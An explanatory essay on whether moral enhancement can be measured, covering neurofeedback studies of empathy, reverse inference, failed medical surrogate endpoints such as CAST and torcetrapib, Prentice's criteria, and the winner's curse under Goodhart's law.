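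Streicher and colleagues, including Earp and Savulescu, have published a plan to review the ethical arguments on both sides. They intend to examine how well the writers use the scientific evidence, including whether they cite it selectively or stress benefits over harms. They also mention a growing concern that psychedelics make people more suggestible and so more vulnerable to unscrupulous therapists and charismatic leaders.

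In one experiment, volunteers given 100 micrograms of LSD moved their opinions further towards those of a reference group, as long as the group's views were not too far from their own. If this also happens with moral opinions, the drug's moral effect will depend on the company in which people take it. They might become a little more like the people around them, whether those people are patient and generous or fanatical. A trial run by kind researchers in a pleasant clinic would record only the good influence.

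## Brain signals and neurofeedback as targets

Volunteers can raise a self-rated empathy score just by expecting to feel more, so some researchers measure brain activity instead. In neurofeedback, participants also watch a live display of their own brain activity and learn by trial and error to move it in the direction the researchers want. Neurofeedback is a particularly clear place to look for Goodhart's law, because participants spend the whole session practising how to move the proxy.

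### How neurofeedback works

A session repeats four steps every few seconds:

1. Record brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, often every two seconds. These changes lag several seconds behind the activity of the brain cells. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, which is much faster but gives only a rough idea of where the activity comes from.
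2. Compute a signal. This may be the average activity of one region or the output of a decoder, a program trained to recognise a pattern spread over many places.
3. Show the signal to the participant, for example as a thermometer that fills up.
4. Reward a rise. The fuller thermometer is usually the reward. The participant tries a memory, an image or a way of paying attention, and keeps whatever works.

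Many studies end with a transfer run, in which the participant tries to raise the signal without the display.

### Training a pattern linked to tenderness

Moll, Weingartner and colleagues (2014) made the best-known attempt to train a moral emotion in this way, reported in *Voluntary Enhancement of Neural Signatures of Affiliative Emotion Using fMRI Neurofeedback*. They analysed data from 24 healthy volunteers in Brazil, in two groups of 12. Before the experiment, each volunteer chose a memory of warm, non-romantic affection for a friend or relative and a memory of pride in an achievement. In the scanner, they relived each memory for 44 seconds at a time, with a neutral memory in between.

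The researchers used the first ten-minute run to train a decoder for each person. An fMRI scan divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels, and the decoder combines them into one number:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is the activity of one voxel compared with the preceding neutral memory. Training the decoder sets the weights (w) and the constant (b) so that, as far as possible, scans from tender memories score on one side of zero and scans from proud memories on the other. During the next three runs, the neurofeedback group saw a ring that became smoother as the score moved further to the correct side. The control group saw rings that changed at random, and they knew the changes were random.

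The table shows how often the decoder classified scans from the tender memories as tender, where guessing would give 50%, and how much tenderness people said they felt, from 0 to 9. The figures for the first run with rings come from subtracting the reported change from the final figure.

| | Tender scans, first run with rings | Tender scans, last run | Felt tenderness before | Felt tenderness after |
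|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurofeedback | 49% | 75% | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Control | 67% | 55% | 6.3 | 6.5 |

The neurofeedback group's signal clearly rose, and the difference in change between the groups was significant (p = 0.002). But the control group started 18 points ahead, and if that lead was due to chance, part of the later reversal was scores moving back toward their average. The gap in the last run alone is a fairer comparison, and it was only just significant (p = 0.04).

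Felt tenderness rose by the same trivial amount in both groups. Twelve people per group are too few to rule out a moderate effect on feelings, but there was no sign of one. The researchers did not measure how the volunteers behaved towards others. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show an increase in tenderness and say the next step is to study behaviour in real life, although they already mention "countering antisocial behavior" in their abstract.

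It is also unclear what the volunteers learned to do. The decoder only had to separate tender memories from proud ones, and the instructions suggested a visit to an old friend for the first and public recognition for the second. Picturing one face in one case and an audience in the other might have been enough to produce a high score. The researchers also retrained the decoder on the previous run each time, so people scored well by repeating whatever they had done before. One volunteer in the neurofeedback group changed how they summoned the emotion in the last run, which the researchers think may explain why the decoder then classified most of the tender scans as proud. If they are right, the score measured consistency at least as much as tenderness.

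### Training the anterior insula

Other researchers train a single region. For empathy, this is usually the anterior insula, a part of the cortex folded deep inside each side of the brain that becomes active both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Listen to your heart*, ran one of the more careful experiments. They showed each volunteer pictures of painful and neutral scenes and located the spot in the left anterior insula that responded most to the painful ones. Then 29 volunteers saw a thermometer that showed activity in this spot, while another 28 saw an identical thermometer that showed activity in a region mostly involved in language. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters were supposed to know who was in which group. All the volunteers tried to fill the thermometer by feeling their heartbeat, without checking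 their pulse or changing their breathing.

The insula was more active in the group with real feedback, and this continued in a transfer run without the display. Pain empathy did not change, either in ratings of the pictures or in the brain's response to them. This looks like causal Goodhart, since the researchers had used empathy to find the region but the volunteers raised its activity by thinking about their own hearts.

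Even the effect on the insula may not be due to neurofeedback. Insula activity did not increase over the four training sessions, so there was little evidence of learning. A separate group used the same heartbeat strategy with feedback from a whole slice at the top of the brain, and their insula activity was not significantly lower than that of the real feedback group. Paying attention to one's heartbeat may therefore activate the insula regardless of the feedback. Zhang and colleagues judged this slice an unsuitable comparison and relied on the language region instead, and they disclosed this change from their registered plan.

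Later work has not found a link to feelings either. *Real-time fMRI neurofeedback boosts heartbeat perception by modulating insula activation pattern*, published in 2025, reports a sham-controlled session of about 40 minutes with 54 people. Those who received real feedback got better at perceiving their heartbeat, but their emotional responses to unpleasant pictures did not change. In an earlier experiment, *Self-regulation of the anterior insula*, activity in the right anterior insula rose steadily over four runs, but there was no training-related difference in people's picture ratings or skin sweating.

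Unlike these null results, some older studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that people who raised their insula activity also changed their ratings of pain, empathy or unpleasant pictures. One of these studies came from Zhang and colleagues' own laboratory. According to the trial registry MedPath, its main outcome was a rating from 1 to 9 of empathic feeling towards painful pictures. This is a one-item questionnaire, so it is open to experimenter demand.

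*Meditation and neurofeedback*, a 2026 review, found that beginners at meditation generally learned to change their brain signals during training but did not sustain the change without feedback, and their behaviour changed inconsistently.

### Reading a feeling off an active region

Researchers who treat a more active insula as evidence of more empathy are making a reverse inference, reasoning backwards from brain activity to a mental state. Experiments usually show that people who feel empathy tend to have an active insula. The reverse inference is weaker the more often the insula is active for other reasons, and it often is. Ruetgen et al. (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, note that the region also responds to cognitive control and to anything that stands out. Berman, Horovitz and Hallett (2013), in *Modulation of functionally localized right insular cortex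 activity using real-time fMRI-based neurofeedback*, located the insula region they wanted to train by asking people not to blink.

Bayes' rule shows how much an active insula tells us:

P(empathy | active) = P(active | empathy) × P(empathy) / P(active)

P(empathy | active) is the probability that a volunteer feels empathy, given that her insula is active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she feels empathy 20% of the time, and that her insula is active in 80% of those moments and in 40% of all others. Her insula is then active with empathy for 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the time, and active without it for 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the time. The probability of empathy when her insula is active is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or about 33%. This is higher than 20%, but about two times out of three when her insula is active, she doesn't feel empathy.

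Now suppose she learns to activate her insula by attending to her heartbeat, so that it is also active in 80% of the moments without empathy. The probability that she is feeling empathy when it is active falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.64) = 20%, the same as without a scan. The region still responds to empathy as strongly as before, but after training its activity is no longer evidence of empathy.

A decoder that uses many voxels can be more specific than the signal from one region, which is an advantage of Moll's method. But it learns to distinguish only the states it was trained on, so a decoder trained on tenderness and pride will also assign one of those labels to boredom or hunger.

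Researchers also have to choose the right feeling to train. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* describes empathy and compassion as having different neural bases. A person can share someone's distress without wanting to help, and training only the shared distress might lead them to avoid people who are suffering.

### How repeatable the scans are

A brain signal that varies a lot from day to day is a poor measure of a person's character. Researchers measure a signal's stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. An ICC of 1 means a second scan would give each person the same score as the first, and by a common convention anything below 0.4 is poor.

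Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 studies of brain activity during tasks in a 2020 meta-analysis and found an average reliability (ICC) of 0.397, according to *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*. They concluded that such scans are not suitable for studying differences between individuals. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports that, in the same meta-analysis, the length of the task, the type of task and the time between scans made no significant difference to reliability.

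Behaviour can be more repeatable than the brain activity that accompanies it. In *The YOUth cohort study*, people did a task that required them to hold back responses. Their performance had an average ICC of 0.85, but two measures of their brain activity during the task had ICCs of 0.44 and 0.52.

Measurement error weakens correlations here, as it did with the economic games. If an insula response and a good measure of kindness had a true correlation of 0.5, and their reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28. As with the IAT, low reliability matters less for comparing groups than for judging one person. The ICC is also low when everybody responds to a task in much the same way, even if the scanner is accurate.

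### Sham feedback and the placebo dispute

Neurofeedback leaves plenty of room for placebo effects because participants work hard, often inside an impressive machine, and watch themselves apparently succeed. In a sham-controlled trial, the comparison group gets the same instructions and equipment, but their display does not follow the trained signal. If both groups improve equally, the benefit must come from effort, attention, expectation or the passing of time.

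Critics argue that these account for most of neurofeedback's reported benefits. A 2025 review, *Neurofeedback*, reports that well-controlled trials have not shown the treatment to be effective for attention deficit disorder. It also reports a trial in which neurofeedback reduced the symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but the trial compared it only with a waiting list, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training the brain signal.

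Defenders reply that sham feedback is not neutral. Moll and colleagues avoided it because they feared it would frustrate participants and make them give up. This worry is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to a control group that knows its rings are meaningless. Discouraged controls also make real feedback look better than it is, so a bad sham can exaggerate a benefit as well as hide one.

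In *Promoting Social Connectedness Through Interbrain Neurofeedback*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sat 57 pairs of strangers side by side with EEG headsets. Each pair saw two brain icons and tried for six rounds to push them together with their minds. For 28 pairs, the icons moved closer when the two people's brain waves became more synchronised. The other 29 pairs received sham feedback, in which a computer moved the icons according to random data. Only the pairs with real feedback felt significantly closer to their partners afterwards, based on questions about closeness, friendliness, liking and trust, and their gain was significantly larger than that of the sham pairs (p = 0.02).

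However, the random data kept the icons further apart, so the sham pairs saw themselves failing. They also reported much less control over the icons, a difference of about 1.2 SD. Strangers who succeed together at an odd task may like each other better than strangers who fail at it, regardless of their brain waves. Cheng and colleagues treat the sense of joint control as part of how synchronised brains bring people together, but their data also fit this simpler explanation. Researchers could separate the two by showing each sham pair a recording of the icons from a successful real pair, so that both groups would see the same amount of success.

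Even a well-matched sham may not keep participants blind to their group. In the heartbeat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants were not told their group, yet more people with real feedback than with sham thought the strategy had helped them.

### Linking the signal to behaviour

A brain signal would be a useful proxy for kindness if people with a stronger signal behaved more kindly outside the scanner and if few other mental states raised it. An enhancement trial would also need evidence that people who raised the signal through training treated others better afterwards than people who had sham feedback. Doctors need the same kind of evidence before they rely on a surrogate endpoint in place of the outcome patients care about.

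None of the neurofeedback experiments described above tested this, and the newest trials probably won't either. FindATrial's *Continuous versus intermittent real-time fMRI neurofeedback for training the anterior insula* describes a planned 90-person trial that looks at heartbeat perception and empathy-related responses. The registry entry for another insula trial, Syfrah (2026), lists brain activity as the main outcome and ratings of pain empathy as a secondary one, but no measure of behaviour towards other people. Adding a staged request for help, like those in the London study, would cost little compared with the scanner.

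### Is a brain signal harder to fake?

Supporters of biological measures can reply that a brain scan, like a blood test for oxytocin, is at least harder to fake than a questionnaire, because anyone can report concern they don't feel, but few people know how to activate their own insula.

This is a fair point about an untrained person who wants to lie, but it is much weaker after neurofeedback, because the training teaches people to change the signal. People can also change it without training. In *Changes in brain activity following the voluntary control of empathy* (2020), the connections between people's brain networks differed depending on whether they took an empathic or a detached view. A volunteer who knows what the researchers want can therefore adopt the right attitude just for the scan. Holding one's breath also alters the fMRI signal across much of the brain, by changing the level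 of carbon dioxide in the blood.

A bigger problem than faking may be that the decoder detects feelings, not how people treat others. Someone who thinks lovingly of her grandmother whenever the word "tenderness" appears is not faking, and the decoder may correctly detect that she feels tender, but she may still be unkind to her colleagues.

Scans might be more useful for correcting sincere mistakes. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy* (2026) reports on a trial of loving-kindness meditation with 108 participants, 54 of whom had scans. Lonelier people rated themselves as less empathic, but their brains' empathic responses did not show the same deficit. Perhaps lonely people underrate themselves, in which case the scan is the better measure. Or perhaps they are right that they connect less with others, and the scan doesn't detect it. To find out, researchers would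 have to observe how the lonely participants treat other people.

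## Surrogate endpoints that failed in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates usually change sooner than the outcomes do, so trials that rely on them can be shorter, smaller and cheaper. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Game scores and brain signals are surrogates in enhancement trials. Unlike enhancement researchers, medical researchers have often later measured the real outcome too, and have sometimes found that a treatment that improved the surrogate was killing patients.

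### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), put the increase in these patients' risk of cardiac death at almost fourfold. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the extra beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with dangerous or severe symptoms before anyone had tested whether they saved lives. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

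The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in people who had survived a heart attack. The researchers first checked that one of the drugs suppressed each person's extra beats, and only then randomly assigned the person to that drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had improved in everyone who entered the trial.

According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, 755 patients took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent sudden deaths, but there were 43 among patients taking them and 16 among those on the placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later results showed that another drug, moricizine, also raised the risk of death. Non-fatal problems such as further heart attacks were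 about equally common in both groups, so a trial that did not count deaths could have missed the harm.

### A drug that raised good cholesterol

People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of it. Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, which lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib.

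After a year on torcetrapib, both surrogates had improved, with HDL up 72% and LDL down 25%. The trial was meant to last four and a half years, but it ended after a median follow-up of 550 days because people on torcetrapib were having more heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports these events in 6.2% of people on torcetrapib and 5.0% of those on atorvastatin alone, and deaths from any cause in 1.2% and 0.8%.

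The researchers could not establish why torcetrapib increased deaths. The drug raised blood pressure, which was the obvious explanation, but patients whose blood pressure rose least died more often than those whose blood pressure rose more. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Only a very large trial could have revealed the harm. With 100 people in each group, about one person in each would have died, and the cholesterol results would have made the drug look successful.

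### Four ways for a surrogate to mislead

Fleming and DeMets set out four ways in which a surrogate can correlate with an outcome and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. The table gives a medical case and an imaginary moral case for each.

| What goes wrong | In medicine | In an enhancement trial |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is off the path that leads to the outcome | Extra heartbeats may be a sign of a damaged heart and not what kills the patient | Generous players are kinder at home, but giving money in a game is not what makes them kind |
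| The treatment changes one path among several | A drug lowers cholesterol, but the patient's other risks continue | A course makes a man more generous and leaves his violent temper as it was |
| The treatment works by a path that the surrogate misses | Interferon prevented serious infections in people with a rare immune disorder without improving a laboratory measure of how well their cells killed bacteria | A course makes people more patient with their children, which no economic game measures |
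| The treatment does harm that the surrogate misses | Torcetrapib raised HDL and also raised the death rate | A drug makes people give more and notice other people's fear less |

Fleming and DeMets think the most important reason surrogates fail is that a treatment can also affect patients in unintended ways, independent of the disease process. They reviewed an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which on average reduced cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and the overall death rate was 1% higher. They also acknowledge that even after a surrogate has failed, researchers can usually only speculate about why.

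A short formula covers all four:

change in outcome = β × change in surrogate + u

Here β is how much the outcome improves when a treatment improves the surrogate by one unit, and u is the treatment's effect on the outcome by all other routes. If the surrogate is not on a causal path to the outcome, β is zero. If the treatment changes only one of several paths, β is above zero but smaller than the correlation between patients suggests. Benefits that don't show up in the surrogate make u positive, and hidden harms make it negative. Researchers can't estimate β or u by measuring only the surrogate.

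### Causal Goodhart

A surrogate that is not on the causal path to the outcome is the clearest case of causal Goodhart, because a treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome. If a damaged heart causes both extra beats and death, the two will correlate among untreated patients, but a drug that removes the beats will leave the damage in place. The mistake was to assume that the correlation would hold when a drug changed one of the two directly.

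Moral proxies are more exposed to this than blood pressure is. High blood pressure damages arteries, so lowering it can prevent a stroke. If giving in a dictator game predicts kindness in daily life at all, it does so because concern for other people causes both, not because the giving causes the kindness. The score is therefore more like a fever. A doctor can bring down a fever with an antibiotic, which treats the infection, or with aspirin, which doesn't. The temperature falls either way, and only the patient's later health shows whether the drug treated the infection.

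A drug could raise a moral score by making people more moral, as an antibiotic lowers a fever by treating the infection, or it could raise the score without doing so, as aspirin lowers a fever but leaves the infection. Citalopram's effect in the shock task, for example, apparently came from a general caution about pain. Researchers can rule out particular explanations of this second kind by adding control tasks, such as the shocks to oneself in the citalopram experiment, but they have to think of each explanation first.

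Causal Goodhart also differs from an undetected side effect, though both can ruin a trial. A drug could raise giving by increasing concern for others, as intended, but also make people too drowsy to look after their children. Their giving scores would then correctly indicate greater concern but be misleading about whether they treat others better.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy*, a study of prostate cancer, lists the usual four criteria:

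1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are associated.
4. The treatment's effect on the true outcome runs through its effect on the surrogate.

Researchers often check the fourth by fitting

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × surrogate

where treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo. If the surrogate captures the whole effect, b should be zero. In other words, two patients with the same surrogate value should have the same prospects whichever group they were in.

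Extra heartbeats failed this test badly in CAST. Patients on the drugs had fewer of them than patients on the placebo, so if the beats had captured the drugs' full effect on survival, fewer patients on the drugs should have died.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows why the third criterion cannot replace the fourth. One example uses adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Suppose that 30% of people on a placebo develop an adenoma and one in ten of those gets cancer, or 3% of the group. A drug cuts adenomas to 20%, but it mostly prevents harmless ones, and one in five of the remaining cases leads to cancer, or 4% of the group. The drug has reduced adenomas by a third and increased cancer by a third, even though nobody in either group gets cancer without an adenoma first. An honesty course could fail in a similar way if it stopped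 people from telling white lies but not from committing fraud.

The criteria have weaknesses. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that the regression does not justify causal claims. Researchers randomly assign the treatment but not the surrogate, so patients with the same surrogate value may differ in other ways. A small trial may also fail to detect a b that is far from zero. Buyse (2011) suggests in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about finding any good surrogate.

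### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse describes a second approach, which tests whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes (the individual level) and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more (the trial level). Testing the trial-level relationship usually takes several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Judging from a surrogate whether a new drug works requires evidence of this trial-level relationship, which a strong individual-level correlation does not provide.

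Suppose four trials each compare a different drug with a placebo. Every trial measures a blood marker and, a year later, the patients' health. The two have a correlation of 0.8 within each group of each trial. The table shows the drugs' effects in standard deviations.

| Drug | Effect on the marker | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

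The two effects are unrelated. The average effect on the marker is 0.5, so we can multiply each drug's distance from that average by its effect on health and add up the results:

(−0.3 × 0) + (−0.1 × 0.3) + (0.1 × −0.3) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0

A total of zero means that the trial-level correlation is zero. The correlation between patients can still be 0.8 because each drug in the example shifts every patient's marker by the same amount and every patient's health by the same amount. Patients' relative positions stay the same, so the correlation within each group does not change. Someone who relied on the patient-level correlation would predict that drug 3 improves health by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 SD, but the drug actually makes patients worse.

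When the trial-level relation is good, researchers can calculate the surrogate threshold effect, Buyse's term for the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the outcome. If the outcome improves by half as much as the surrogate, and the prediction has a margin of error of 0.2 SD, a new drug must raise the surrogate by more than 0.4 SD for the predicted benefit to be statistically significant. For the data in the table, no rise in the marker would be enough.

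Even a good trial-level relation between a surrogate and an outcome may not hold for a new kind of treatment. Baker and Kramer point out that statins and hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin both lower cholesterol, but statins prevent heart attacks while the hormone therapy increases them.

### How often accelerated approvals hold up

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In return, the manufacturer must run a confirmatory trial. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, credit this pathway with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. They cite an analysis in which half of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2021 had become full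 approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

A drug can gain regular approval without a confirmed benefit, however. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, 16 had left the market and 23 still had trials under way. Only 27 of the 90 had been shown to lengthen patients' lives. Another 30 had not done so in randomised trials, and the effect of the other 33 on survival was unknown. Of the 51 with regular approval, 25 had evidence of longer survival.

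A drug can help patients without lengthening their lives, so survival alone can understate its benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 and counted improvements in either survival or quality of life. After more than five years, 19 had improved neither, seven had no results yet, and 20 had improved at least one. The study also found that 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval relied on surrogates again. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, none of the 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020 relied on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, but seven of the 19 between 2021 and 2023 did.

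The pattern is similar outside cancer. *Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) covers 50 products that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. The FDA had converted 19 of them to traditional approval, ten using surrogate measures. A US law passed in late 2022 lets the FDA require manufacturers to have the confirmatory trial under way when it grants accelerated approval. This should shorten the wait for results, but the law does not specify what the trial must measure.

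These figures describe surrogates that had a biological rationale and had persuaded a regulator. Patients may not know how uncertain these surrogates are. Manyara and colleagues looked for a trial report that showed how to tell participants that the main outcome was a surrogate, found none, and had to adapt a passage from a protocol.

### Moral proxies under the same tests

Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for often grade a surrogate on three levels of evidence, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. The lowest is a plausible mechanism linking the surrogate to the final outcome, the next is an association between the two across individuals, and the highest is an association between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on the outcome. The table grades the main moral proxies in the same way,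 using the studies described earlier.

| Proxy | Plausible link to moral behaviour | Association between people | Association between treatment effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | Yes | Average correlation of 0.14 with field behaviour | No data |
| Moral dilemmas | Disputed, since people disagree about which answers are better | Hardly any with lying, bribery or generosity | No data |
| Implicit bias tests | Yes | Average correlations of 0.10 to 0.27 | Scores moved, behaviour hardly did |
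| Empathy questionnaires | Yes | About 0.1 with skill at recognising feelings | No data |
| Brain signals | Weak, since many mental states produce them | Not measured | No data |

Prentice's criteria are harder still to apply. The first requires a treatment known to change the true outcome, which the drug trials never measured. The second is easy to meet, because citalopram, propranolol and MDMA have all changed some score. The third holds weakly for most proxies. Nobody can check the fourth without data on the outcome.

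Suppose somebody did collect the data, running a trial of a compassion course and recording donations for a year. The course raises giving by £40 a year on average. Among people with the same dictator game score, those who took the course still give £30 more than those who did not. The game score accounts for only £10 of the £40, so a researcher who used it alone would underrate the course. If the course had raised game scores but left donations unchanged, she would have overrated it.

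Trial-level validation needs even more data. With ten trials, the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The trials must also be large, because noise would hide most plausible effects in small ones. Buyse notes that a single large trial can be enough if researchers can divide it into units such as countries. A group of laboratories could therefore run one trial at ten sites, with the same game and follow-up at each. The result would apply only to similar treatments, since a score that tracked the effects of a compassion course might not track those of a pill.

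### Final outcomes for moral trials

Moral trials would need outcomes that matter in themselves, as death and disability do in medicine. There are at least four candidates.

| Outcome | Where the data would come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Police and court records | Misses undetected crime and applies only to offenders |
| Violence | Incident reports from prisons or clinics, reports from partners | Rare in most groups of volunteers |
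| Sustained donations | Bank or charity records | Depends on income and on which causes count |
| Reports from family or colleagues | Regular questions about specific acts | Raters may like the person or know which treatment she had |

None of the experiments with citalopram, propranolol or neurofeedback described earlier measured any of these, nor did the game and dilemma experiments with MDMA and psychedelics. Some other trials have. In 2002, Bernard Gesch and colleagues reported a trial in which 231 young British prisoners took either a placebo or capsules of vitamins, minerals and fatty acids. Those who took the supplements committed about a quarter fewer disciplinary offences. A Dutch trial with 221 prisoners, published in 2010, also found fewer incidents in the supplement group, but no significant improvement in measures of aggressiveness, many of them self-reported. If both results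 are right, the treatment worked by a path that the surrogate misses, and researchers using only questionnaires would have judged it a failure.

For training, the best example is a school programme in Chicago that teaches teenage boys to question their first reaction in a confrontation. Two randomised trials published by Sara Heller and colleagues in 2017 found that it cut arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50% while it ran. Roland Griffiths and colleagues used informants in a study published in 2006, in which they gave psilocybin to 36 volunteers. Two months later, people who knew the volunteers reported changes that agreed with the volunteers' own accounts, although it is hard to keep informants from knowing who took the drug. Sustained donations seem to be the least studied of the four.

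These trials had different aims, and few of the researchers would have described their work as moral enhancement, but the trials show that the outcomes can be measured. The Chicago and prison trials also studied groups in which arrests or offences were common, which keeps a trial affordable. If 40% of released prisoners reoffend within a year and a treatment reduces this to 30%, a trial needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 1% of ordinary adults commit a violent act in a year and a treatment reduces this to 0.75%, the trial needs about 22,000 people in each group, almost three times as many as ILLUMINATE had.

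### Medicine has survival, but what does morality have?

One could object that the comparison with medicine fails here. Doctors can check a surrogate against survival because everybody agrees that survival is good, but there is no agreed moral outcome to validate a game score against.

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, describe the outcomes that matter as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", and these can conflict. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, improved patients' capacity for exercise, but in a later trial 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on the placebo. Some breathless patients might reasonably accept that risk to climb the stairs again, and others might not. Doctors have no agreed way to weigh easier breathing against years of life, so they measure both and report them separately.

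Enhancement researchers could do the same with outcomes on which moral views agree. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about the footbridge dilemma, but both want fewer people to beat their partners. A treatment that reduced such violence without increasing some other harm would be an improvement on almost any moral view, and Douglas recommends looking for changes of this kind.

The objection still partly holds. The agreed outcomes mostly concern serious wrongdoing, and most people who might take a moral enhancer are not violent. A trial would have to measure whether they became fairer, more honest or more generous, and the disputes about weights still apply to those traits. Some outcomes that look safe, such as reoffending, can also mislead. American civil rights protesters went to jail repeatedly for sitting at segregated lunch counters, and a pill that made people more obedient would have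 lowered their reoffending rate.

A patient on milrinone gets both the easier breathing and the higher risk of death, so she can decide whether the exchange is worth it. With moral enhancement, the gains and losses often fall on different people, and better measurement would not change that. A drug might make a man gentler with his family but less willing to report his employer for dumping waste in a river. His wife and the people downstream will judge the result differently, and he is not entitled to decide for all of them.

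## Picking the best of many candidate drugs

Before paying for a trial large enough to measure donations or violence, researchers have to choose which treatments to test. If they run small laboratory trials of many candidates and pick the one with the best score, that score will usually overstate the treatment's effect because it is partly luck. This happens even if the score is a fair measure and nobody cheats.

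### Why the winner disappoints

This is regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe it with a very simple model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. For a drug trial,

observed effect = true effect + error

Suppose that true effects vary from drug to drug along a bell curve centred on zero, and that the errors follow a bell curve too. To find out how much true effect to expect for each unit of observed effect, we need the slope of a regression of one on the other:

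slope = covariance of true and observed effects / variance of observed effects

The error has nothing to do with the true effect, so the covariance is just the variance of the true effects. The variance of the observed effects is the sum of the true variance and the error variance. This gives

expected true effect = observed effect × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The fraction is below 1 whenever there is any error, so a drug with a good score is, on average, worse than it looks. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage. Testing more drugs does not change the fraction, but it tends to raise the best score, because the luckiest of many noisy results is usually further from the truth than the luckiest of a few. The resulting overestimate of the best drug is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most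 overestimated the item's value.

### Twenty candidates

Suppose the true effects of 20 drugs on giving in the dictator game average 0, with an SD of 0.1. Some drugs increase giving slightly, some reduce it slightly, and hardly any increases it by more than 0.2 SD. Each drug is tested in its own trial with 32 people on the drug and 32 on a placebo, a fairly typical size for this field. The standard error of each result is √(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.25 SD.

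The true variance is 0.1² = 0.01 and the error variance is 0.25² = 0.0625, so the observed effects have an SD of √0.0725, or about 0.27. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 SD above the mean. The best drug will therefore look as if it has an effect of about 1.87 × 0.27 = 0.50 SD. Its expected true effect is

0.50 × 0.01 / 0.0725 = 0.07 SD

The best of the 20 drugs has a true effect of about 0.19 SD, but the trials are too noisy to identify it reliably. A drug with a score of 0.50 has a 23% chance of reducing giving.

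A team looking at the winning result would have little reason to suspect a problem, because an effect of 0.50 SD with a standard error of 0.25 just reaches statistical significance. But if all 20 drugs were useless, the best would still show an effect of about 0.47 SD on average, so the winning score provides almost no evidence about whether the batch contained a drug that works.

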